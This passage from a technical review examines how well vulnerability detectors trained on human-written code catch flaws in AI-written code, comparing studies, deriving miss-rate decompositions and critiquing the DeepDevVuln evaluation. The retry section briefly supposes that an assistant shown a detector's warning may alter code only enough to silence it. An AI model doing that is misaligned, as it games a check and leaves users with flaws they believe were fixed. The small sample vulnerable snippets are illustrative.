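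The main experiment covered 3,500 programs written by seven models. COBALT flagged 55.8% of them, with rates ranging from 25% for cryptography tasks to 87% for integer arithmetic. The experiment did not include human-written code for comparison.

In a smaller test, Blain and Noiseux had models review proven flaws in code the models had written, and the models identified 70 of 89. The test contained no safe programs, so a model that reports a flaw in every program would have scored 89 out of 89.

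### The same tasks, solved by people and by models

High rates of flaws in AI-written code don't show that it is worse than human-written code, or even different. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Its benchmark, VulBench-CPP, has 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming-contest tasks. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of them, with three attempts per task. The other 1,695 are solutions that people submitted to the contests, at most two per task.

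The researchers checked the programs in several ways. They used two static analysers, Cppcheck and Clang-Tidy, and the model checker ESBMC. They also compiled the programs with sanitizers and ran them on the public test inputs for each task:

| Method | AI-written programs flagged | Human-written programs flagged | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers (programs that compiled) | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 |
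| ESBMC (programs with a verdict) | 56.9% | 60.1% | 0.75 |
| Cppcheck | 38% | 45% | 0.68 |
| Clang-Tidy | 30% | 59% | not reported |

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the odds ratio is the odds for AI-written programs divided by the odds for human-written ones. A ratio above 1 means the AI-written programs were more likely to fail. For the sanitizers, the ratio is 2.15 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03). The estimate accounts for similarities between solutions to the same task and for differences in how many tests the programs passed.

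Among programs that ran at least one test, sanitizers reported errors in 15.5% of the AI-written ones and 4.3% of the human-written ones, an unadjusted odds ratio of about 4. The adjustment for tests narrows this gap considerably, so much of it seems to come from AI-written programs that were also wrong in other ways. The human-written programs had an advantage because contest judges had already accepted them, while each AI-written program was a first draft.

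Among programs that passed every test, the result was reversed. Sanitizers flagged 1.8% of the AI-written programs (14 of 764) and 3.6% of the human-written ones (27 of 748). These counts are small, and the groups aren't really comparable. Only 19% of AI-written programs passed all their tests, compared with 75% of human-written ones, so the AI-written programs that passed were probably for easier tasks. Still, the result is relevant to a screen that runs on pull requests, since by then developers have usually discarded or repaired code that fails its tests.

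The sanitizer reports also differ in kind. The table gives the number of affected programs per 100 that compiled:

| Kind of flaw | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 5.05 | 0.66 |
| Heap buffer overflow (CWE-122) | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Null pointer use (CWE-476) | 0.59 | 0 |
| Division by zero (CWE-369) | 0.38 | 0 |

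Integer overflows were about eight times as frequent in AI-written programs as in human-written ones, and heap overflows, which affect memory that a program requests while running, were about ten times as frequent. Out-of-bounds reads were more frequent in human-written programs. The ratios are less precise than they look, because a rate of 0.24 per 100 represents only four human-written programs. Among the models, Gemma had the most integer overflows and no out-of-bounds reads, while Qwen had about as many out-of-bounds reads as people did.

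ESBMC gave the opposite result, with an odds ratio of 0.75 (0.61 to 0.92). It reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs, and on a larger share of the human-written programs than of the AI-written ones. Many of its findings also depend on inputs that the task rules out. In one program, ESBMC found that `n - 1` overflows if n is −2,147,483,648, the lowest possible integer, although n is a number of days in that task.

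<br>

The sanitizers and ESBMC mostly flagged different programs. Of the programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280. Both methods flagged 120, or 7% of the 1,817 programs flagged by at least one. Of the 537 programs that only the sanitizers flagged, ESBMC had reached no verdict on 438 and had passed the other 99. One of those 99 has a counter that overflows after about two billion iterations, but ESBMC followed each loop for only ten.

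Testing a learned detector on VulBench-CPP would therefore give two quite different miss rates, depending on which labels serve as ground truth. Mahmud and colleagues also point out that if ESBMC flags 60% of human-written programs, the 62% it flags in FormAI-v2 is no sign that AI-written programs are less safe. The two studies did, however, use different settings and kinds of program.

Contest programs are short and self-contained, and their input comes from a judge, not an attacker. An overflow in one usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas the same mistake in a network service could let someone take over the machine. Mahmud and colleagues tested three models much smaller than frontier models, and make no claims about the larger ones. The study is good evidence that AI authorship can change the mix of flaws, but it doesn't show what the mix is in a production codebase.

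### Other languages and real projects

Whether AI-written code has more flaws also depends on the language. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, assembled 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. They gave descriptions of human-written functions from open-source projects to three AI assistants (OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder) and asked each to implement them. In Python and Java, Semgrep reported more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI-written functions. In C, the human-written functions had more high-severity memory problems.

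This reverses part of an earlier conclusion. The conference version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), covered only Python and Java and concluded that AI-written code has more high-severity vulnerabilities.

The result for C seems to conflict with the sanitizer results from VulBench-CPP, but the AI-written functions were only about half as long as the human-written ones, which left fewer places for a mistake. A function from a mature project also has to handle special cases that its description may not mention. In addition, Semgrep works from patterns, and Cppcheck, another static analyser, also flagged human-written programs more often in VulBench-CPP. AI-written C code may really have fewer of the flaws that static analysers recognise and more of those that appear only when the program runs.

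Studies of existing projects avoid artificial tasks, but researchers have to determine who wrote the code. For *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues used a classifier to identify AI-written files in 1,000 popular GitHub projects and in more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records. They report that some CWE families are overrepresented in AI-written code. They also found nearly identical insecure snippets in unrelated projects, which they suggest came from the same models.

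The classifier isn't accurate enough to support much of this. On a test set with equal numbers of AI-written and human-written files, it recognised 72% of the AI-written ones, but its precision of 71.6% implies that it also labelled about 29% of the human-written ones as AI-written. At that error rate, it would report a 29% share of AI-written code in a project that had none, which is higher than the 25% and 27% that Wang and colleagues report for Java and C. The error rate may be lower on current projects, since the human-written test files date from 2008 to 2010. But if the classifier mistakes repetitive human-written code for AI-written code, flaws typical of repetitive code will seem typical of AI. People also copy insecure snippets from one another, so recurring snippets don't prove that a model was involved.

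*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined public GitHub files explicitly credited to AI tools. CodeQL found no flaw with a CWE number in 87.9% of them. The true share of clean files is probably lower, because CodeQL missed two thirds of the flaws that the manual review found in GPT-4o's code. The kinds of flaw depended more on the programming language than on the AI tool. If this holds generally, a team's programming language may predict which kinds of flaw its assistant will introduce better than its choice of assistant does.

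### Missing checks

Several studies report that models leave out checks that a careful programmer would add. *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (2024) compared C code by GPT-4o with human-written solutions to the same problems. According to Livshits's summary of the study, static analysis found 11.2% more security issues in GPT-4o's solutions to LeetCode programming exercises than in the human-written ones, and 7.1% more in its implementations of standard algorithms. The missing code was often a check on the size of a buffer or a guard against integer overflow. In one example, a function stores a value in a table without checking any of its inputs.

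Asking the model to repair its code helped only partly. In 30 files with known problems, the number of issues fell from 58 to 44. Overflows in memory requests fell from 40 to 24, but out-of-bounds array accesses rose from 15 to 18.

FormAI-v2 fits this pattern. Uses of a null pointer, like the one that can follow the unchecked `malloc` in `save_user`, account for 38% of its findings, more than any other kind. But FormAI-v2 has no human-written programs for comparison, so the figure doesn't show that models omit these checks more often than people do. In VulBench-CPP, Cppcheck found an ignored return value, another kind of missing check, in 0.9% of human-written programs and in at most 0.04% of the programs written by any model.

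If assistants tend to omit checks, slice-based detectors are poorly suited to catching those omissions. VulDeePecker's slices leave out null checks, and the real-world training data for both VulDeePecker and SySeVR contains no flaws that developers fixed only by adding lines.

### Names, comments and regularity

Two programs can have the same flaw and still look very different to a neural network. Improta and colleagues measured how predictable code is by training a simple language model on sequences of n tokens, and then calculating its cross-entropy on other code:

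H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(t_i | t_(i−n+1), …, t_(i−1))

Here t_1 to t_N are the tokens of the code, and p is the probability that the model gave each token based on the n − 1 tokens before it. The perplexity, 2^H, is easier to interpret. A value of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. By these measures, the code of different AI models was similar in style, and human-written code differed from it. AI-written functions also had about half as many branches as human-written ones, and they often repeated the same boilerplate. The conference version also mentions unused constructs and leftover debugging code.

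Preparing the input for a detector removes some of these differences:

| Feature | VulDeePecker's gadgets | Raw text of a function |
|---|---|---|
| Names of variables and functions | Replaced by `VAR1`, `FUN1` and so on | Kept |
| Comments | Left out by slicing | Kept unless someone removes them |
| Unused local variables | Mostly left out by slicing | Kept |
| Unused parameters | Kept, under new names | Kept |
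| Choice of library functions | Kept | Kept |
| Order of operations | Kept within the slice | Kept |

Renaming makes AI-written and human-written code more alike, since the choice between `buf`, `userInputBuffer` and `b2` no longer matters. If the main difference were in naming, VulDeePecker would have an advantage over LineVul, which takes the function's text as it is. But renaming doesn't remove a preference for certain library functions or a habit of arranging statements in the same way. Unused parameters also remain, because the function's first line, which lists them, becomes part of the gadget.

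Leftover debugging code could even help VulDeePecker, since a forgotten `printf` that displays `digits` would bring the copy loop in `save_user` into a gadget.

Sometimes a difference in style determines whether a tool can process code at all. When Mahmud and colleagues first ran ESBMC on VulBench-CPP, it failed to parse 90% of the human-written programs but only 23% of Gemma's, which were written in a more conventional style. The main cause was one line, `#include <bits/stdc++.h>`, a shortcut popular with contest programmers that loads the whole standard library. It appears in 84% of the human-written programs and none of Gemma's. After the researchers replaced it and made two other small edits, the failure rates were 21.5% for the human-written programs and 22.7% for Gemma's.

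There is also evidence that AI-written and human-written code are similar. Tihanyi and colleagues counted 32 C keywords, such as `if`, `return` and `struct`, and found that their frequencies in FormAI-v2 closely matched those in Big-Vul. The comparison shows that models write ordinary-looking C, as we would expect after training on so much of it, but we can learn little from it about whether their mistakes look ordinary too. For example, replacing `strcpy` with `snprintf` can remove a vulnerability without changing any of the counts, because both are library functions, not keywords.

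Mahmud and colleagues also found that AI-written and human-written programs have the same main kinds of flaw but differ in how often each occurs. They cite a study by Asare and colleagues in which Copilot completed code at places where people had once introduced a vulnerability. Copilot was less likely than those people to introduce one, though the result varied with the kind of flaw.

### More recent models

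Most of these results come from models that developers have largely stopped using. FormAI-v2's newest model is GPT-4o-mini from 2024, and the three in VulBench-CPP aren't much newer. There is less evidence about models from late 2025 and 2026.

In *Broken by Default*, COBALT flagged 49.2% of the programs by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower rate than Claude, at 48.4%. The ranking may be more reliable than the rates, because all the models had the same tasks and analyser.

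Improta and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks from a benchmark they had built from especially problematic functions. Semgrep reported security problems in about a third of the model's solutions, mainly injection flaws and mistakes in concurrent code. The rate for ordinary work is probably lower, because the researchers selected tasks for which earlier code had triggered warnings. But the result shows that a much stronger model still triggers the same classes of warning.

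Farhad and Dass cite a result from SecRepoBench, which tests how well models complete code in real C and C++ projects. GPT-5 produced code that was both correct and secure in 39.3% of cases. The other 60.7% includes completions that were incorrect but not vulnerable.

The security company IOActive (2026) tested 27 models and coding tools with 730 prompts that didn't mention security. It classified 31.6% of the samples as "fully exploitable", with the highest rates in configuration files such as Dockerfiles. This evidence is weak because 72 automated detectors made the classifications, and automated tools did poorly when Firouzi and Ghafari compared them with human reviewers.

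LLMVul records the date and the assistant for every function, so it could be used to study how the flaws have changed as models improved. Farhad and Dass leave that question to future research. But if newer assistants avoid `strcpy` and similar library functions, the share of LLMVul functions labelled vulnerable will fall, even if overflows in hand-written loops are as common as before.

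## How a miss rate carries over from human-written to AI-written code

A detector's miss rate can change on AI-written code because the mix of flaws is different, or because flaws of the same kind take a different form. If we know the miss rate for each kind of flaw, we can calculate how much each cause contributes to the change.

### The mix term and the form term

For each kind of flaw c, let h(c) be its share of the flaws in human-written code and a(c) its share in AI-written code. Let m_H(c) and m_A(c) be the detector's miss rates on that kind in human-written and AI-written code, at the same threshold. The overall miss rates are weighted averages:

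M_H = Σ h(c) · m_H(c)

M_A = Σ a(c) · m_A(c)

Now subtract M_H from M_A, and add and subtract Σ a(c) · m_H(c), the miss rate if AI-written flaws differed only in their mix:

M_A − M_H = Σ [a(c) − h(c)] · m_H(c) + Σ a(c) · [m_A(c) − m_H(c)]

The first sum is the mix term and the second is the form term. Economists split wage gaps in much the same way with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) relates that decomposition to similar methods for machine-learning models.

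Here is a hypothetical detector with three kinds of flaw. All the rates and shares are invented:

| Kind of flaw | h | a | m_H | m_A | Mix (points) | Form (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −3 | +3 |
| Use after free | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +10 | 0 |
| Missing check | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | +6 | +3 |
| All flaws | 1.0 | 1.0 | 28% | 47% | +13 | +6 |

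The miss rate rises from 28% on human-written code to 47% on AI-written code. Of that increase, 13 points come from a different mix of flaws and 6 from differences in the form they take. A team could predict the 13 points without running the detector on any AI-written code, by combining the miss rate for each kind of flaw in human-written code with a reliable estimate of the AI-written mix. This gives a miss rate of 41%. To measure the other 6 points, the team would have to test the detector on AI-written flaws.

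The split isn't unique. If we weight the change in form by the human-written mix instead, we attribute 11 points to mix and 8 to form in the same example. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this choice by comparing the miss rates on a shared mix, which gives most weight to kinds that are common in both populations. Their method attributes about 12 points to mix and 7 to form here. It also works for kinds that occur only in AI-written code, for which m_H(c) doesn't exist.

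A bigger difficulty is that the split between form and mix depends on what counts as a kind of flaw. Suppose that 10% of human-written buffer overflows and 40% of AI-written ones are in hand-written loops, and the rest are at library calls. If a detector misses all of the overflows in loops and 10% of those at library calls, its miss rate on buffer overflows is 19% for human-written code and 46% for AI-written code. This 27-point rise is due entirely to form if all buffer overflows count as one kind, but entirely to mix if those in loops and those at library calls count as separate kinds. So a study that reports the split also has to report how finely it divided the flaws.

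For a slice-based detector, it makes sense to treat flaws without a key point as a separate kind. They never reach the network, so their miss rate is 100% in both human-written and AI-written code, and they add nothing to the form term. But they have the largest possible effect on the mix term. If their share of all flaws grows from 5% to 15%, replacing flaws that the detector misses 10% of the time, the overall miss rate rises by 9 percentage points.

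### What each term implies for a remedy

When the mix of flaws is the problem, Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting the existing training data to resemble the new population. For a vulnerability detector, this means giving more weight to the kinds of flaw that assistants often produce, and human-written examples may be good enough. When the form of the flaws is the problem, they suggest collecting and labelling new data or changing the model's inputs. For a detector, that would mean labelling AI-written examples or preprocessing the code to remove differences in style.

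In the hypothetical example, eliminating the form term would still leave a miss rate of 41%. Lowering the miss rate on use-after-free errors from 50% to 20% would do more, cutting the AI-written rate by 12 points and the human-written rate by 6. Neither approach helps with flaws that have no key point, which need new key points or a different tool.

### How much the mix could matter

The mix term is large only if a detector is much better at some kinds of flaw than at others. *It Only Gets Worse* (2025) tested one such detector, SySeVR, which classified 93% of samples correctly for integer overflow, 60% for use after free, 49% for null pointer use and 38% for command injection. These figures are accuracies, so both false alarms and misses lower them.

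Because these results are so uneven, the mix term could be positive or negative. In the contest programs that Mahmud and colleagues tested, integer overflows made up about half of the sanitizer findings in AI-written code and less than a third of those in human-written code. The larger share of overflows would probably lower SySeVR's miss rate, whereas more missing null checks would raise it.

Missing checks are also difficult for newer tools. *DREA* (2026) presents a detector made of language-model agents. It did best on flaws where dangerous data flows to a sensitive operation and worst on flaws where something is missing. It scored between 0% and 20% on improper access control, depending on the underlying model.

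Other detectors' miss rates vary less across flaw types. *One-for-All Does Not Work! Enhancing Vulnerability Detection by Mixture-of-Experts (MoE)* (2025) reports that CodeBERT missed 62% of flaws in Big-Vul's four most frequent categories and 68% in the other 84. If each group's average stayed the same, the mix term would be only 6 points even if every flaw moved from the frequent group to the rare one. WAVES, the detector in *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025), finds about 56% of the flaws for most CWE types. Its miss rate of roughly 44% should stay about the same under most changes in the mix, but it's too high for a screen to rely on.

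### Will the flaws look familiar?

Language models were trained largely on human code, including its mistakes, so they may produce flaws that a detector has already been trained to find. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 known bugs from open-source Java projects and gave seven models the code that came before each one. When a model's next line was buggy, it was identical to the historical bug in 44% of cases on average, and in 83% for GPT-4o. A detector that flags the original bug should also flag an exact copy.

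The experiment made copying likely, though, because the models started from the same code as the original programmer, and the bugs come from a popular public dataset that the models may have memorised. The bugs are also general ones, not specifically vulnerabilities.

There is some evidence that AI-written code in general would be familiar to a detector trained on human-written code. Improta and colleagues found that simple language models trained on human-written code predicted AI-written code fairly well. Models trained on AI-written code did much worse on human-written code, with perplexities of 96 to 143 in C. We would expect this if assistants use a narrower range of the patterns that people use. Most of the difference in predictability came from names, which VulDeePecker replaces, but some remained after the researchers replaced names and literals with placeholders.

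The simpler structure of AI-written functions might also make their flaws easier to find. In *It Only Gets Worse*, researchers simplified 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions in four ways, and all seven detectors missed fewer flaws after each change. When the researchers removed calls to external functions, LineVul's miss rate fell from 98% to 63%, while its false alarm rate rose from about 1% to 9%. Still, people simplified these functions by hand, and assistants may write short functions partly because they leave out checks.

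The opposing argument is that AI-written flaws look too much like safe code. According to *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), Ray and colleagues found in 2016 that buggy code is less predictable to language models than other code. A detector may have learned to use this awkwardness as a sign of trouble. An assistant tends to choose likely tokens, so its mistakes may not be awkward at all. Consider this invented fragment, where `copy` has room for `size` characters:

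```c
/* Copy the name and make sure it is terminated. */
strncpy(copy, name, size);
copy[size] = '\0';
```

The last line writes one byte past the end of the buffer. The correct version uses `copy[size - 1]`, a common way to fix an overflow, so a detector's training data probably contains many similar lines labeled "safe".

Using a language model as the detector doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites studies in which small changes to code altered such models' verdicts without changing what the code did.

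A change of form can greatly reduce a detector's recall. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) showed this for one kind of bug, the use of the wrong variable. Its detector, trained on bugs that a program had inserted into correct code, was almost perfect on a test set made the same way. When real bugs from GitHub replaced the inserted ones in the test set, recall fell by 56%. The kind of bug was the same, so the drop was almost entirely due to form. But random insertions may well differ more from human mistakes than AI mistakes do, so the size of the drop is little evidence of what would happen with AI-written code.

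### What would settle the question

Farhad and Dass write that recent work has shown detectors trained on human-written code may not generalise to AI-written code, but the study they cite, by Ding and colleagues, tested only human-written code. Farhad and Dass's own list of open research questions better describes the state of the evidence.

A direct test would run one detector on matched human-written and AI-written flaws, and on safe code from both sources. The possible explanations predict different results:

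- If assistants repeat familiar mistakes, the detector should miss fewer of the flaws that have a near-copy in its training data.
- If their code is too fluent, the detector should give lower scores to all AI-written code. Misses would go up and false alarms would go down.
- If their style simply confuses the detector, the miss rate and the false alarm rate should add up to something closer to 100%.

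Researchers could also ask an assistant to rewrite human-written functions that have known flaws, then confirm that each flaw remains by running an input that triggers it. The mix of flaws would be the same in both versions, so any change in the miss rate would come from the form. However, assistants may write differently when they start from somebody else's code.

Either test needs many confirmed flaws. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% for one kind of flaw, researchers would need about 200 flaws of that kind from each source. In the benchmark by Mahmud and colleagues, sanitizers flagged only 43 human-written programs across all kinds of flaw.

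### What passes the screen

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable, and the detector has a false alarm rate of 5%. It passes 855 of the 900 safe functions. At a miss rate of 28%, it also passes 28 vulnerable ones, so 28 / 883 = 3.2% of the functions it passes are vulnerable. At a miss rate of 47%, the share is 47 / 902 = 5.2%.

In general, if p is the share of functions that are vulnerable before screening, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the vulnerable share of the passed code is

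v = p · m / [p · m + (1 − p) · (1 − f)].

The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

v / (1 − v) = [p / (1 − p)] · [m / (1 − f)]

Passing the screen multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable by m / (1 − f), which is 0.29 at the lower miss rate and 0.49 at the higher one. If m and f add up to 1, the factor is 1 and passing the screen doesn't change the odds.

The results also depend on the share of functions that are vulnerable before screening. Farhad and Dass labelled 7.2% of functions vulnerable, and starting from that share instead of 10% gives 2.2% and 3.7%. An assistant that writes fewer flaws could therefore compensate for a detector that misses more.

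### Retrying until the code passes

A coding tool could discard flagged code and have the assistant try again until something passes. Suppose that each attempt is independent and has the same chance p of being vulnerable. An attempt passes with probability s = p · m + (1 − p) · (1 − f), and it passes and is vulnerable with probability p · m. The accepted code is vulnerable if this happens on the first attempt, or on the second after one rejection, and so on:

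p · m · [1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + …] = p · m / s

This is the same as v, so retries leave the vulnerable share of accepted code at 3.2% or 5.2%. But more vulnerable functions get through, because every request now ends in accepted code. At the lower miss rate, about 32 out of 1,000 requests end in a vulnerable function, compared with 28 without retries.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same point about models that keep writing solutions until one passes a set of unit tests. They also found that problems that take more attempts tend to be harder, and that accepted solutions to them are more often wrong. Retries can therefore raise the vulnerable share of accepted code. In an extreme case, the assistant writes a flawed function on every attempt for 10% of tasks and never for the others. If each flawed version has an independent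 28% chance of passing the detector, it takes 3.6 attempts on average for one to pass. The vulnerable share of accepted code then returns to 10%, the same as without screening.

Retries that pass the detector's warning to the assistant aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't apply to them. The assistant may repair the flaw or only change the code enough to stop the warning.

### One missed pattern, many users

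Many people ask the same assistant for similar things, and it often makes the same mistake. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models build web applications and scanned the results with CodeQL and Semgrep. They scored how consistently flaws recurred, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The models scored between 31% and 51% across different programs with the same feature, such as file upload, and between 12% and 36% across rewordings of the same request. These scores cover only flaws the scanners could find, so flaws they miss could recur more or less consistently.

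Switching assistants may not vary the vulnerabilities much. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models received the same prompts for small automation programs, and only three of the vulnerabilities were unique to one model. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that similar suggestions could lead to similar vulnerabilities at several large companies.

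A trained detector normally gives identical code the same score every time, so if it misses a pattern once, it misses every copy. This doesn't change the average number of misses, but it makes the number much less predictable. For n flaws with miss rate m, where ρ is the correlation between any two misses, the variance of the number missed is

n · m · (1 − m) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ].

A detector with a 47% miss rate is expected to miss 4,700 of 10,000 flaws. If misses are independent, the standard deviation is about 50. A correlation of 0.01 between misses raises it to about 500. If all the flaws are copies of one pattern, the detector misses either all 10,000 or none. If it misses them, an attacker who finds one can exploit the rest the same way.

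Repetition also makes the miss rate harder to measure. At a correlation of 0.01, a test on 1,000 AI-written flaws is about as precise as one on 91 independent flaws.

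## Tests of detectors on AI-written code

Few published studies have tested detectors trained on human-written code on a coding assistant's output. The earliest seems to be a Microsoft study, *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime* (Chan, Kharkar and colleagues, 2023), which used a detector called DeepDevVuln to discard vulnerable suggestions from four code models. The share of vulnerable coding scenarios fell by 62% to 90%, depending on the model. This doesn't mean that the detector missed 10% to 38% of the flaws, because the experiment doesn't yield a miss rate. The few later experiments don't yield one either.

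### DeepDevVuln and its training data

Chan and colleagues wanted to warn developers about vulnerabilities as they type, when the code often doesn't parse yet. They trained on human-written code from LGTM, a GitHub service that ran the static analyser CodeQL on public repositories. They relied only on CodeQL for labels, treating code with warnings as vulnerable (about 510,000 examples from 8,815 repositories) and code without warnings as safe (5 million examples). The examples cover seven languages, but JavaScript and Python account for 81% of the vulnerable ones and C++ for only 1.4%.

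To imitate unfinished code, the researchers took blocks such as functions and `if` statements and cut each one at a random character. If the block was vulnerable, the cut came before the flaw. In the earlier `find_user` function, which is open to SQL injection, it might fall in the middle of a word:

```python
# Context
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.exe

# Block to classify
cute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
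```

DeepDevVuln receives both parts with a separator between them. It is CodeBERT, the language model behind LineVul, with a new output layer. Fewer than 10% of the training examples were vulnerable, so each training pass used all the vulnerable ones and an equal number of safe ones, with a different safe selection each time.

For a test with better labels, the researchers searched GitHub for pull requests that fixed certain flaws and confirmed 100 of the flaws by hand. Nearly half were SQL injections. DeepDevVuln missed 37% of these human-written flaws (a recall of 63%). With only 100 flaws, the true miss rate could be from about 28% to 47%. The 906 safe examples were short excerpts from files in which CodeQL had found nothing. The published precision of 59% implies the detector flagged about 44 of them, a false alarm rate of about 5%.

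### Filtering the suggestions

For AI-written code, Chan and colleagues turned to scenarios that Pearce and colleagues had created to study GitHub Copilot. Each scenario is an unfinished program that invites one particular weakness, together with a CodeQL query that searches for it. Chan and colleagues used 29 Python scenarios and added 11 in JavaScript, which they took from CodeQL's public documentation. They then proceeded as follows:

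1. A code model wrote 25 completions for each scenario.
2. CodeQL checked each completion for the targeted weakness. Completions that it couldn't analyse because of syntax errors dropped out.
3. A scenario counted as vulnerable if CodeQL found the weakness in at least one completion.
4. DeepDevVuln discarded every completion that it classified as vulnerable, and CodeQL checked the rest again.

The table gives the number of vulnerable scenarios out of those with at least one completion that CodeQL could analyse:

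| Code model | Before filtering | After filtering | Reduction in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 7 of 7 (100%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 71% |
| code-cushman-001 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 5 of 19 (26%) | 74% |
| code-davinci-002 | 24 of 26 (92%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 62% |
| text-davinci-003 | 21 of 27 (78%) | 2 of 24 (8%) | 90% |

CodeGen is an open model, and the other three are early OpenAI models. All four are long out of date. The paper gives CodeGen's size as 2 billion parameters in one place and 6 billion in another. CodeGen produced code that CodeQL could analyse in only 7 of the 40 scenarios.

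The abstract reports a reduction of "up to 90%", which is the result for text-davinci-003. The introduction gives the same figure but omits "up to". For all four models together, the share of vulnerable scenarios fell from 91% to 23%, a reduction of 75%.

### Why the reductions aren't miss rates

To calculate a miss rate, we would need to know how many vulnerable completions there were and how many of them the detector passed. Chan and colleagues counted scenarios instead. If a scenario has k vulnerable completions and the detector misses each one independently with probability m, the scenario stays vulnerable with probability

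1 − (1 − m)^k.

For code-davinci-002, 7 of the 24 vulnerable scenarios (29%) stayed vulnerable. The paper doesn't report how many completions were vulnerable, so the detector's miss rate per completion is unclear. It would be 29% with one vulnerable completion per scenario, but only 3.4% with ten if the detector missed each one independently. However, a model's completions for one scenario are often similar, and if the detector catches either all of them or none, the miss rate would again be about 29%.

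Filtering also reduced the number of scenarios with a completion that CodeQL could analyse from 85 to 70, counting each model separately. DeepDevVuln had discarded every completion in the other 15, so they dropped out of the denominator. This makes the detector look slightly worse. If all 25 scenarios for code-cushman-001 had stayed in the calculation, the reduction would have been 80% instead of 74%. But a developer in one of the lost scenarios would have received no usable suggestion, and we can't tell whether some of the discarded completions were fine.

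The study doesn't report false alarms on clean completions, so even a 90% reduction in vulnerable scenarios is hard to interpret. Suppose that every scenario has 25 valid completions, one of them vulnerable, and a filter discards 90% of all completions at random. The vulnerable completion survives in 10% of scenarios, and at least one completion survives in 93%. Among scenarios with any completions left, the share with a vulnerable one therefore falls from 100% to 11%, which is an 89% reduction from random filtering alone. With ten vulnerable completions per scenario, the same filter would achieve a reduction of only 30%. DeepDevVuln probably did much better than chance, since these scenarios tend to produce many vulnerable completions, but the published counts aren't enough to prove it.

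### CodeQL in both training and scoring

The most serious problem is that CodeQL was used both to label the training data and to judge the final results. If CodeQL has no rule for some form of a flaw, DeepDevVuln had no examples of it labelled as vulnerable to learn from. If the detector misses such a flaw, CodeQL misses it too, and the scenario counts as clean. The JavaScript scenarios are especially favourable to the detector because they come from CodeQL's documentation.

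CodeQL misses many flaws in AI-written code. In the review by Firouzi and Ghafari, it missed 66% of the flaws in GPT-4o's code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a similar result for Copilot from the creators of SecurityEval, another set of security prompts. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%, so CodeQL missed at least three quarters of the flaws.

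If CodeQL finds only 34% of all flaws, a detector that catches 90% of the flaws CodeQL finds could miss from 3% to 69% of all flaws, depending on how many of the others it catches.

DeepDevVuln's results on human editing show that the choice of labels can matter a great deal. Microsoft deployed the detector in a VS Code editor extension with about 100,000 daily users. Chan and colleagues collected 6.7 million JavaScript snippets from three months of use, ending in January 2023. CodeQL found flaws in about 1,284 of them. DeepDevVuln could catch up to 90% of these while flagging about 1% of all snippets. Its miss rate was therefore about 10% by CodeQL's labels, compared with 37% on the flaws that the researchers confirmed by hand. The languages, flaws and possibly the thresholds also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

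The detector flagged 1% of 6.7 million snippets, or about 67,000, and CodeQL confirmed fewer than 2% of those warnings. Many of the others may have been correct, since CodeQL works poorly on fragments. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure precision in this deployment. They also didn't separate code that people typed from code an assistant suggested, so the results can't be used to compare the two.

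### Whether human-like code is easier to screen

OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with human feedback, which tends to make a model's output more natural. Chan and colleagues suggest that this explains the strong result on the model, because its code looks more like a developer's and a detector trained on developers' code may find its flaws more easily. *The FormAI Dataset* (2023) likewise traces flaws in the models' code to mistakes in human code.

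The study is weak evidence for the conjecture, because the researchers didn't measure how human-like each model's code was and the difference between the models could easily be chance. After filtering, 7 of the 24 vulnerable scenarios stayed vulnerable for code-davinci-002 and 2 of 21 for text-davinci-003. The conjecture is still plausible, and if it's right, detectors might do better as models improve.

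A simpler possible explanation is that the detector was equally good at spotting both models' flaws. The model text-davinci-003 produced vulnerable code in fewer scenarios, so it probably also had fewer vulnerable completions in each one. If the detector missed 5% of vulnerable completions, about 30% of scenarios with seven such completions would stay vulnerable, but only 10% of those with two. These figures almost exactly match the study's results for the two models.

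### Ranking suggestions instead of flagging them

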